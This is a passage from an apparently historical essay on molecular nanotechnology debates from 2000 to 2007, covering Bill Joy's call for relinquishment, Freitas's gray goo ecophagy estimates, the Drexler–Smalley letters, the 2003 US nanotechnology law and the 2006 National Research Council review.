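Joy then went through the possible defenses. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the rest. Drexler's active shields could malfunction like an overactive immune system and attack the biosphere. Legal liability would not help either. He cited a 1989 paper by David Forrest, later Foresight's representative on standards, who had pointed out that no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere.

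That left relinquishment, Joy's term for giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." His models were the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He expected enforcement to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

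The 1972 biological weapons treaty is a less helpful precedent than Joy supposed. Governments that signed it gave up the weapons but continued biological research, whereas Joy wanted to restrict the knowledge itself. He conceded that the new technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses" and that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble permitted work. He did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons program.

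Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in a hotel bar had started Joy worrying, replied in October. His *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Freitas and Merkle later added that a ban would mainly slow the responsible groups who would otherwise build defenses. They quoted Reynolds's example of an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets, after which German missiles hit London "rather than the other way around." The missiles came nearly seventy years after the law and had many other causes, so the example proves little. But Joy did move toward his critics. By late 2003 he was saying that the technologies would not stop themselves and that society should "give the good guys a head start," which was close to what Drexler had proposed in 1986.

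### Why gray goo would run hot

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at Zyvex, responded to the essay with the first quantitative study of the danger, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He asked how fast replicators could eat the living world, a process he named global ecophagy. His replicators had to live on plants and animals, rather than on the bottle of prepared chemicals assumed in Drexler's doubling example.

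He first calculated how fast the replicators could multiply if nothing slowed them. The smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and contain enough carbon to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. One replicator's descendants could reach that mass in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

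Some of the obstacles are easy to get around. Wind would take about a month to spread replicators around the world from one place, but an attacker who seeded 10,000 places from aircraft could cut this to six hours. A shortage of sulfur might slow copying up to 41-fold in the designs of the time, though later designs might need less sulfur.

Waste heat is a harder limit to get around. Drexler had estimated that ordinary methods of molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 million joules for each kilogram of product. For the last round of copying, Freitas allowed for up to that much heat per kilogram of the Earth's living matter, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total, about what the Earth receives from the Sun in 33 days. If the replicators released it in two hours, they would give off nearly 400 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and by Freitas's formula the surface would reach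 about 1,200 kelvin. Wood can catch fire at about 500 kelvin, so the replicators would burn the living matter they feed on.

To avoid this they would have to slow down. A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, the Earth's surface sits at 281 kelvin (8°C) when it radiates exactly what it receives from the Sun. At 285 kelvin it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Getting rid of 5 × 10²³ joules at that rate takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas gave as about 20 months. Hotter replicators could finish sooner:

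| Surface temperature | Shortest time for the last round of copying |
|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | about 20 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | about 4 months |
| 373 K (water boils) | about 12 days |
| 500 K (wood can ignite) | about 3.5 days |
| 1,000 K | about 5.5 hours |

Freitas chose four degrees of warming because he thought climate scientists of the time would notice it immediately. Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds could keep the surface at 300 kelvin only if they started slowing down after converting 0.001 percent of living matter. The last 17 or so doublings would then take about seven months, and satellites that measure infrared radiation could detect the warming.

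All these times assume wasteful chemistry. Drexler thought a nearly reversible process might in theory give off only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, which would cut the 20 months to 14 hours. Freitas answered that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and that photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, still uses about 38 million joules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

Readers soon found other gaps. Peter McCluskey, an investor who posted a critique online, objected that replicators could kill living things without converting them. Machines that only disabled their victims would need less energy, and he thought they might spread about ten times faster than Freitas's limit. He was also uneasy with the suggestion that detection was the hard part, and compared the problem to AIDS and wildfires. In a May 2000 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a participant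 doubted that temperature readings alone would reveal replicators whose owner had scattered them widely before they began to grow.

Freitas's "gray dust" scenario is less reassuring than his summary, which says that every case he examined seemed to allow early detection. In this scenario, airborne replicators use sunlight to build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. They would dim the Sun by one percent after about 1.85 days and block it completely after two, leaving three and a half hours between the first measurable dimming and darkness. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning. Freitas's defense was a planet-wide net carried by non-replicating nanorobots, launched from a million sites, each holding 88 kilograms of them. The net could sweep the atmosphere in a day, but only if somebody had already built 88,000 metric tons of nanorobots and put them in position. Joy called this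 kind of shield "outlandishly dangerous."

Freitas recommended infrared surveillance, long-term research on defenses, and an immediate international moratorium on building "autonomous foraging replicators." The moratorium would still allow computer simulations and designs that receive their instructions by broadcast. Within weeks of Joy's essay, a leading designer of these machines had asked for a ban on the kind Joy feared most, though the two men still disagreed about how much else to give up.

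### From *Prey* to the Royal Society

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, reached many more people than Freitas's calculations, which few outside the field read. According to the University of Toronto Magazine's plot summary, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, infect people and cause them to melt. Crichton's robots had most of the abilities that the Foresight Guidelines told designers to leave out.

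In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canada-based organization that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, published *The Big Down*, a report asking governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had a way to assess the risks. The group's immediate concerns were toxic particles and corporate control. Among the risks of replication, it worried more about "green goo," meaning engineered organisms, than about gray goo. Douglas Parr, the chief scientist of Greenpeace UK, expressed a similar view in a newsletter issue that Rocky Rawstern edited in early 2005. Parr thought that combining nanotechnology with biotechnology could lead to self-replicating "machines" much sooner and with fewer conceptual leaps.

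In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and some put "gray goo" in the headline. In July 2004 the prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He wanted regulators to take care with a powerful new technology, and mentioned thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, as a warning.

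By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the whole field. Their report, published on July 29, 2004, dealt with self-replicating machines mainly in an annex and found no sign that anyone could build one in the foreseeable future. The working group was much more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. It did not support a moratorium, but it recommended that regulators treat these materials as new chemicals and that companies keep them out of the environment as far as possible until more was known.

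Gray goo had helped put nanotechnology on the front pages, but the policy that followed was about nanomaterials. The MNT safety community had supplied the frightening image, but it gained almost nothing for its own concerns because the academies considered them too remote to need a policy.

### How frightened the public was

Two surveys from 2004 suggest that gray goo worried journalists and scientists more than it worried the public. In the United States, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University surveyed 1,536 adults by telephone. More than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Forty percent expected more benefits than risks, 22 percent expected more risks, and the rest thought the two would be about equal. Respondents ranked the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices as the most important risk to avoid. The other risks in the top four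 were arms races, economic disruption and inhaling nanoparticles, so runaway robots ranked lower. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology discussed the ranking in Rawstern's newsletter.

In Britain, the polling firm BMRB interviewed 1,005 people aged 15 and over in January 2004 for the Royal Society's study. Twenty-nine percent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer some definition of it. Of those who could define it, 68 percent thought it would improve life and 4 percent, or about eight people, thought it would make life worse.

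Most respondents had barely heard of the subject, and the Americans ranked dangers that the interviewers had described to them, so the answers are weak evidence of what people worried about unprompted. But seven in ten people in Britain did not recognize the word "nanotechnology" less than a year after the prince's headlines, so fear of gray goo could hardly have been widespread there. Scott Mize, Foresight's president, told Rawstern that the group most concerned about gray goo seemed to be "the media itself."

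The people who had heard of gray goo and reacted to it were more likely to be reporters, officials and researchers than members of the general public, so they were probably the main audience for the advocates' retreat. They included Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who accused Drexler of scaring the public. CRN, however, had treated the press coverage in December 2003 as a sign of "significant public concern."

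### A factory instead of a replicator

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, CRN's director of research, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. "Exponential" refers to production equipment that can make more production equipment. Phoenix and Drexler kept this feature of the first designs but argued that it did not require a self-sufficient machine.

Blacksmiths can use one set of tools to forge another without anyone fearing that the tools will spread out of control. A nanofactory would expand production in the same way. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's 1992 design as a system that turns a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram product in about an hour. If the products are parts for a second factory, the owner can assemble them and then use both factories to make two more. In notes from a conversation with Phoenix, Open Philanthropy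 (2014) calculated that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month.

The machines inside the factory would not need to find raw material or carry a full set of plans. They would be fixed in place and would work only on purified material supplied to them. Enabling them to find their own material would add a lot of complicated machinery without making the factory more productive, so a manufacturer would have no reason to do it. The paper's abstract, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), concludes that anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited." Freitas had called for a similar prohibition four years earlier.

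CRN had already explained how far such a factory was from gray goo. The small machines in a nanofactory would have only one of the five capabilities on the list that Freitas and Merkle quote, which is fabrication. They would lack mobility, a protective shell, onboard control and metabolism. To make gray goo, somebody would have to invent those four and fit everything into a microscopic body, including a computer that could interpret the complete blueprints. CRN concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point."

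This argument is persuasive for a finished factory. But "at any point" goes too far, because it covers every stage of developing a technology that nobody had developed. Bacteria already have all five capabilities, and Drexler's 1981 plan began with biological molecules. Researchers who took that route by modifying living cells would not be starting with inert tools. CRN did accept that physics permits gray goo and that somebody might build it deliberately, perhaps for blackmail or, like people who write computer viruses, for the challenge.

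### Correction or damage control

The advocates said that none of this was new. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) said that *Nanosystems* did not even mention free-floating assemblers. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that researchers had begun discarding small self-replicating systems "more than a decade ago." *Nanosystems* supports them on this. It described a factory of fixed machines in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay, so the advocates cannot have invented the design to answer him.

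The timing of the announcement is harder to explain on technical grounds. Foresight's Guidelines of June 2000 were still mostly about replicators, though *Nanosystems* had been in print for eight years. In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, apparently from early 2003, CRN wrote that scientists did not yet know enough to say whether gray goo was even possible. That December, CRN called gray goo a small issue in a press release answering a *New York Times Magazine* article published the same day. The statements are compatible, since the first was about a foraging machine that somebody might build and the second was about factories. But no experiment in between explains the change of emphasis.

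The clearest evidence of motive comes from Foresight. Rawstern's newsletter reprinted Drexler's reasons for telling supporters to "de-emphasize" self-replicating machines as a goal. The first two were that it was better not to advocate goals "seen as impossible" or "seen as dangerous." Only the third, that current factory designs did not use such machines, was technical. In *Briefing Document*, CRN's executive director, Treder, also warned that misunderstandings about nanobots "may hinder research."

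So the design was a real correction, and they publicized it when they did as damage control. Drexler came close to admitting this in 2004, when he said what he would have done differently. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he would have chosen a less catchy name than gray goo and started describing a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet sooner. In 1992 that description would have been a routine update, but by 2004, after a bestselling novel and a royal controversy, many people took it for a reversal.

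Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, cites headlines including the BBC's "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'." Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had him saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that powerful non-replicating weapons were a far more serious danger. The second statement was closer to his view, but it was much more complicated than the message he was trying to replace.

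### What the advocates still feared

Drexler now said the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology "in a world dominated by economic and strategic competition." CRN expected weapons that do not replicate to be easier to build than gray goo, more efficient, and more attractive to militaries, whose own territory gray goo might destroy.

The factories themselves would make an arms race more dangerous. A country that could double its production in days would not need years to build an arsenal, and its rivals might not have time to respond. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix put a fast arms race leading to global war at the top of their list of dangers, which also included economic disruption, oppressive government and environmental damage. They thought some form of international regulation might be necessary. GiveWell's outside review, *Risks from atomically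 precise manufacturing* (June 2015), reached a similar ranking. GiveWell expected the technology to make new weapons substantially easier to develop, and to let people produce them cheaply from a very small industrial base. It was highly uncertain whether anyone could make gray goo at all, and thought doing so would take a deliberate design.

The Foresight Guidelines therefore mainly addressed the lesser danger. Mize told Rawstern that following them would prevent gray goo, but they offered little protection against a government that wanted weapons and controlled its own factories. Stopping such a government would require treaties and inspectors, and a nanofactory could fit in a small building that would be easy to hide from inspectors.

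Dropping the gray goo warning did not make the advocates' remaining warnings easier for skeptics to accept, because an arms race in nanofactory weapons would still require someone to build a nanofactory. In early 2005, CRN expected nanofactories in ten to fifteen years.

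## The dispute with chemists and the federal nanotechnology program, 2000–2004

In January 2000, about two months before Joy's essay appeared, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal program to expand and coordinate research at the scale of atoms and molecules. Supporters of MNT had some reason to hope for a share of the money, because Drexler had testified at Al Gore's Senate hearing in 1992 and Gore was now vice president. But the program mostly paid for other work, and one of its leading advocates argued publicly that the machines Drexler proposed could never exist.

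### A program defined by size

The federal program's first budget request was $464 million, for fiscal year 2001, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the report that accompanied a bill of the same name. The request for fiscal year 2004 was $849 million, or 83 percent more, and ten agencies took part. The agencies had been running the program for about three years when Congress wrote it into law in 2003, the year some accounts give as its start.

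*Will Small be Beautiful?*, by the historian McCray (2005), lists three parts of the official definition of nanotechnology. The work had to take place at lengths of 1 to 100 nanometers, create structures whose small size gave them new properties, and involve control at the atomic scale. A molecule is about one nanometer across. Between that size and 100 nanometers, a material often behaves differently from a large lump of it, partly because a much larger share of it is surface. For example, cutting a one-centimeter cube into cubes ten nanometers wide increases the total surface area from 6 square centimeters to 600 square meters.

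Many established fields fitted this definition. Chemists who made catalysts could qualify, as could engineers who designed disk drives and makers of sunscreen, which the House committee named as a product already on sale. Drexler's assembler would also have qualified, since its arm was to be only a hundred atoms long. The definition therefore did not exclude MNT, but an agency that needed results to show Congress could get them much sooner from products like sunscreen than from the assembler.

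McCray describes how Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer, set out in the mid-1990s to rid nanotechnology of its exaggerated claims and make it a national research priority. Even so, science managers predicted a trillion-dollar market by 2015 and about two million jobs, and officials told Congress that the field could change almost everything people make. McCray thinks Drexler and his allies prepared the way for "more conventional and staid research programs" by bringing the subject to policymakers' attention.

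Some members of Congress still seemed to have the earlier vision in mind. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, quoted Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, telling the House in November 2003 that the country was moving from miniaturization "to an age of self-replication." The journal argued in early 2004 that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, since nobody would spend billions on better clothing. This oversimplifies their motives, because the committee's report also dwells on electronics, medicine and competition with other countries, but the program did benefit from expectations its research was not designed to meet.

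### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes and now worked mainly on carbon nanotubes. He had also spent about a decade campaigning for a national nanoscale research effort. In September 2001 he published the best-known attack on Drexler's machines, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, in Scientific American. According to its subtitle, such robots will "never" arrive.

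Smalley pictured an assembler that picks up single atoms and places them where the designer wants. In a chemical reaction, the neighboring atoms also move and affect the result, so he argued that full control would require a separate manipulator, or finger, for each of them. Fingers are also made of atoms, so they can't be much smaller than what they hold, and enough of them would not fit around one reaction site. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not let go in the right place.

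The phrases spread widely. Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote about the dispute in *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile phone/iPod/Ford Fiesta?*, said Smalley was good at soundbites.

Smalley concluded that self-replicating robots were "simply not possible in our world." But as Freitas and Merkle pointed out, both of his objections are to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication. If mechanical positioning can't control a reaction, a fixed nanofactory won't work any better than a free-moving replicator. The factory design that Phoenix and Drexler published in 2004 therefore addressed the fear of gray goo but did not answer Smalley's chemical objections.

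### Four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*

In 2003 Drexler replied with an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, arranged for Smalley to answer and for each man to write once more. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the four letters, which the magazine ran as a cover story on December 1.

Drexler's first letter accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. Drexler said that since 1981 he had proposed guiding reactive molecules into place, which does not require gripping individual atoms. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers that grip atoms, and that assemblers would not need them either. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and closed by citing Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible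 are probably wrong.

Smalley began his reply by apologizing for any offense and saying that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology. He took Drexler's letter as agreement that fingers could not place single atoms, and argued that fingers would do no better with larger building blocks because those have more atoms to control.

He then asked where a self-replicating robot would get its enzymes, and how it would choose the right one or notice that one had broken. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy. Living things make many materials, but not silicon crystals, steel or aluminum. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wrote, chemists had missed it for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

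Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain "no enzymes, no living cells." He had mentioned enzymes to show that selective chemistry doesn't require fingers, and Smalley had mistaken them for a component of the factory. In the factory, positioning devices would hold two molecules in the best position to react and keep other molecules away. Chemical groups built into the tool near the reaction site could provide some of the effects of a solvent.

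The factory would be developed in stages, as in his 1981 plan, starting with simple molecular machines. These would form in liquid by self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to guide them. He thought separate science projects would never produce such a factory without a coordinated engineering program.

Smalley's last letter was much less friendly. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He also wrote that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the right reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. A robot arm would usually produce some reaction, he argued, but seldom the one its designer wanted. He thought the list of reactions that mechanosynthesis could perform reliably would be "very, very short," and that anything better would need a tool much like an enzyme, working in a liquid.

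### What neither man settled

Smalley described fingers gripping single atoms, which is not what Drexler proposed. Smalley's concern about sticking is more relevant, because a tool must bond to the molecule it carries and later release it. A diagram printed with the letters shows Drexler's answer for one reaction. A tool carries a small carbon group to a surface, where the group bonds. The arm then twists by 90 degrees to break one of the group's bonds to the tool, and pulls to break the other. This answer is specific but theoretical, and neither Drexler nor Smalley cited an experiment that had tried it.

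In his final letter, Smalley objected that an arm holding a molecule controls only a few of the motions that decide a reaction's outcome, which was a better objection than his famous one. The arm can set six numbers, three for the molecule's position and three for its angle, but it takes sixty numbers to describe the positions of twenty reacting atoms. Smalley thought a carefully shaped surrounding structure was needed to guide the rest. Drexler replied that bonds already hold most of the atoms in place. Both points are correct, but how much guidance the bonds supply depends on the particular molecules, so no general argument could decide the matter.

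Drexler stressed that machines would keep the wrong molecules apart, which prevents many of the side reactions that trouble ordinary chemistry, while Smalley was concerned that the right two molecules might react in the wrong way. Drexler's claim about speed does not remove that concern. He expected the molecules to collide more than a trillion times a second and each production step to take about a millionth of a second. That allows about a million collisions per step, so even a reaction that is unlikely in any one collision can become nearly certain. But an unwanted reaction between the same two molecules has just as many chances to occur. Drexler's remedy was to choose other molecules or a different product, but this does not establish how many good choices there are.

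A factory would need a very low error rate. Suppose a part contains a million atoms, about as many as Drexler's original assembler arm, and each step adds one atom. If one step in a thousand fails, practically no part will be perfect. At one failure in a million, about 37 percent of the parts will be perfect, and at one in a billion, 99.9 percent. Drexler expected well-chosen steps to be as reliable as the switching operations in a computer, with spare machinery to make up for breakdowns. Smalley expected the wrong reaction "most of the time." Neither man offered measurements that could show who was closer to right.

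Both men also claimed too much. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, but an incomplete plan does not show that the idea is impossible. He also overstated how much water enzymes need, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some keep working in organic solvents that contain very little of it. Drexler wrote that his analysis had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny, but most chemists had ignored *Nanosystems* and few qualified people had tried to refute it, so the analysis had not been tested much.

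Drexler and Smalley might have agreed on more if they had discussed cost and time. A machine can be physically possible and still take a century to build. To support his claim that such a machine could "never" be built, Smalley had to rule out every design, and he did not. Drexler needed only one workable design to prove him wrong, but a government deciding what to fund would also want to know how long the chemistry might take.

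### Why a safety warning became a funding issue

Smalley's second objection did not depend on the chemistry. According to Baum, Smalley thought speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. In a passage that Drexler later quoted back to him, Smalley urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" frighten them away and said the NNI should go forward.

The timing helps to explain his concern. Joy's essay appeared in the spring of 2000, while the agencies were waiting for Congress to approve the program's first year of funding, and they had to request money again every year. Because the two shared a name, a voter who wanted to stop gray goo might well oppose funding for nanotubes. The House committee cited recent public arguments over biotechnology and quoted a National Academy of Sciences review, which found that speculation about nanotechnology,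 much of it "wildly uninformed," had already caused some public fear.

Researchers in Smalley's position could have told the public that replicators were a distant danger that somebody should study. Saying that replicators were impossible was simpler, because it dismissed the danger without affecting the rest of nanotechnology. Smalley seems to have believed it sincerely, and a scientist with a stake in a conclusion may still be right. But because the conclusion was convenient for him and his colleagues, they had little reason to examine it closely.

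Smalley gave an example of the harm he had in mind. Before he spoke to about 700 middle and high school students near Houston, hundreds of them wrote essays on why they were "nanogeeks," and he read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he said most were deeply worried about them. Perhaps fifteen essays by keen students are weak evidence about children in general.

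Drexler drew the opposite conclusion about funding. He argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be like unilateral disarmament. He warned that false reassurance would eventually expose Smalley's colleagues to a backlash. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, agreed that denying both the promise and the peril would backfire, and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. To go along with this, a nanotube chemist would have had to accept a public association with weapons and runaway machines in exchange for money for a project that most chemists did not expect to work.

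The House committee took a milder view than either side. Its report recommends early research on social and ethical concerns, including "molecular assembly technologies" and machines more intelligent than people, partly because careful study would increase public support. But the committee voted down an amendment by Brad Sherman and Chris Bell that would have reserved at least five percent of the bill's funding for this research, or about $36 million in the first year.

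### From H.R. 766 to the Act

The advocates came closest to getting the review they wanted in the spring of 2003. On April 9, the U.S. House Committee on Science held a hearing on the effects of nanotechnology on society. The hearing's background paper cited Joy's essay, and the witnesses included Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, by then Foresight's president. According to Freitas and Merkle, Peterson and Kurzweil later advised on the wording of amendments, and some of the language came from the Foresight Guidelines.

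On May 1 the committee accepted two proposals for studies by the National Academy of Sciences. Both appear in H.R. 766, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). David Wu's amendment called for a study, within three years, of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The panel would identify the main obstacles and seek as much consensus as possible. If it judged the technology feasible, it would also estimate when commercial production might begin and recommend a research agenda. This was close to the fact forum Drexler had proposed in 1986. Sherman's amendment called for a second study, within six years, of whether safe development required standards or guidelines. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on May 7, according to NIH's legislative summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

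The final law came from a Senate bill, S. 189. The Senate passed it on November 18 and the House on November 20, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 3. In U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), section 5 orders regular outside reviews of the federal program and adds two one-time studies:

| Subject | H.R. 766 (May 2003) | The Act (December 2003) |
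|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, with obstacles, a timeframe and a research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly," with no timeframe or agenda |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | In the safety study | In the study of responsible development |
| Encryption and defensive technologies | Included | Included |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Included | Omitted |
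| Human intelligence | "Human brain extenders" | "Enhancement of human intelligence" |
| Use of nanotechnology to develop AI | Included | Included |
| Deadline for the safety study | Six years after enactment | Part of the first review, due June 10, 2005 |

The final law called for both a study of molecular self-assembly, in section 5(b), and a safety study, in section 5(c), which kept the references to replicators, encryption and AI nearly intact. Freitas and Merkle quoted 5(b) and mistakenly wrote that the law called only for the self-assembly study. Much of the language that Foresight's people had helped to write therefore became law, with an earlier deadline than the House had set. Congress has since changed the reviews from every three years to every four, but the provisions for both studies are still in the U.S. Code.

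The advocates were right about the feasibility study. Chemists had already demonstrated self-assembly many times, and it is not mechanosynthesis. Glenn Reynolds, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, compared the new assignment to a study of whether integrated circuits were feasible. The study still had some relevance, since Drexler himself wanted to begin with self-assembly. Congress had also kept the phrase about manufacturing "materials and devices at the molecular scale," and Reynolds hoped that the reviewers would read it broadly. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) did so to some extent, dividing the question into two parts and considering more than self-assembly.

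The change was deliberate. The New Atlantis recounts that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies in mainstream nanotechnology, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had been at work, but defended the result. He said Congress and the scientific community had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions," as reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. The industry newsletter *TNT Weekly* was at first glib about the bill but later accepted that the wording was meant to exclude MNT, according to the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*. It is less clear whether Congress would have made the change without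 the Alliance's request.

Chris Phoenix objected, in remarks published by Nanotechnology Now (2003), that studying molecular manufacturing was the only way to judge its potential impact and that suppressing discussion could be dangerous. But a study might not have settled much. The letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* had shown how little anyone knew about which reactions would work, and a careful panel would probably have said so. The study's most useful product might have been the research agenda, because chemists could have tested the specific reactions it listed instead of just arguing about fingers. A firm negative verdict would also have helped people who cared about safety, since they could have turned to other dangers.

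Without the feasibility study, the safety study was easier to set aside. Congress had asked experts whether the country needed rules for releasing self-replicating machines, but not whether anyone could build them, so a panel could reasonably answer that the question was premature. The omission of "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" also mattered, because it was the item closest to the question of who should be allowed to have the technology, and the advocates were coming to see deliberate misuse as the main danger.

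The law also authorized about $3.68 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008, with none set aside for molecular manufacturing. An authorization only permits later spending, but this one gave the mainstream program a secure place in federal policy.

### Drexler's standing after the Act

The magazine issue that printed the four letters is dated two days before the president signed the law. In it, Drexler called an independent review of molecular manufacturing a "necessary and long-overdue first step." By then both houses of Congress had approved the bill, which did not include such a review.

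Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the exchange with Smalley as part of a struggle over what nanotechnology meant and who could speak for it, with consequences for funding and legislation. Smalley had a Nobel Prize and a laboratory, and the government program fitted his definition of the field. On that view, he could prevail without proving that assemblers were impossible, as long as officials and other scientists concluded that they could support nanotechnology without taking a position on Drexler's machines.

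Scientists had been making this distinction for years. McCray records that *Science* called Drexler the "apostle of nanotechnology" in 1991 and that one critic spoke of "nanoreligion." Other critics complained that advocates were using up political goodwill that laboratory scientists had earned. The federal program's size made such complaints more pressing, because researchers now had much more to lose from being associated with these advocates. In early 2004 Modzelewski described the ideas of Drexler and his supporters as "comic relief" in emails to Reynolds, who had helped draft the Foresight Guidelines.

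In October 2004 *Wired* published *The Incredible Shrinking Man*, a profile of Drexler by Ed Regis, who had written an earlier book about him and his ideas. It portrays Drexler as the founder of a field whose scientific establishment had pushed him out. That is a fair description of his standing with the people who controlled funding, but he had not lost that standing through a technical defeat. Smalley's best objection and Drexler's request for a proper review were both still unanswered.

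## How the predicted machines failed to appear, 2005–2026

In 2003 Congress changed a planned study of molecular manufacturing into a study of molecular self-assembly. The National Research Council committee that carried out the study examined molecular manufacturing anyway. So Drexler got an independent review, though it was only a few pages in a book about the federal program.

### The 2006 review

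Drexler told a meeting held for the review that molecular manufacturing was feasible. Clayton Teague, who headed the federal program's coordination office, replied that everyone in the program thought it was "of international importance." David Berube, a communication scholar, estimated that molecular manufacturing was at least 50 years away. The Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* called his figure a guess, like everyone else's.

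The committee easily answered the question Congress had asked, because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so beyond some level of complexity hardly any of the products will work.

Drexler's proposal was harder to judge. The National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the factory he proposed could perform, how often it would make mistakes, how fast it would run or how much energy it would waste. The theoretical arguments used accepted science but depended on many ideas that experiments had not demonstrated. The committee also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

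The committee compared work on molecular manufacturing to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, though the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957, while nobody has built a space elevator. The committee did not say which of the two it expected molecular manufacturing to resemble.

The committee came closest to giving a date when it discussed lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. The newest factories in 2006 made features 90 nanometers wide. If manufacturers kept halving that width about every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. (Eight halvings give about 0.35 nanometers, roughly the size of an atom.) The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they became that small.

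The committee asked for basic experiments critical to the long-term goal, and for proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in their own right. It wanted funding to go to investigators who could produce demonstrations and connect them to the theory. This was sensible advice, but few of the people who most wanted a nanofactory had laboratories, so it didn't help them.

### The 2007 roadmap

The next year the Foresight Nanotech Institute helped publish a research plan, *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), with partners who were surprisingly respectable given how Drexler's dispute with Smalley had ended. Battelle, a nonprofit that helps run US national laboratories, co-sponsored the plan, and three of those laboratories hosted working meetings. The steering committee included the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber and Fraser Stoddart, who later won a Nobel Prize. The participants gave their views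 as individuals, and the document included a notice not to attribute those views to their employers.

By this time advocates called the technology atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The roadmap recommended work on two routes to it. One used scanning probes, whose needles are sharp enough to detect and sometimes move single atoms. The other used biological molecules. DNA would form a frame with numbered attachment points, engineered proteins would attach other components to it, and later machines would string together new building blocks somewhat as a ribosome does.

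The recommendations for the probe route show how much was missing. Experimenters still needed needle tips with a stable, repeatable shape, and tips that could sense whether they had picked up or released a molecule. Design software was another priority.

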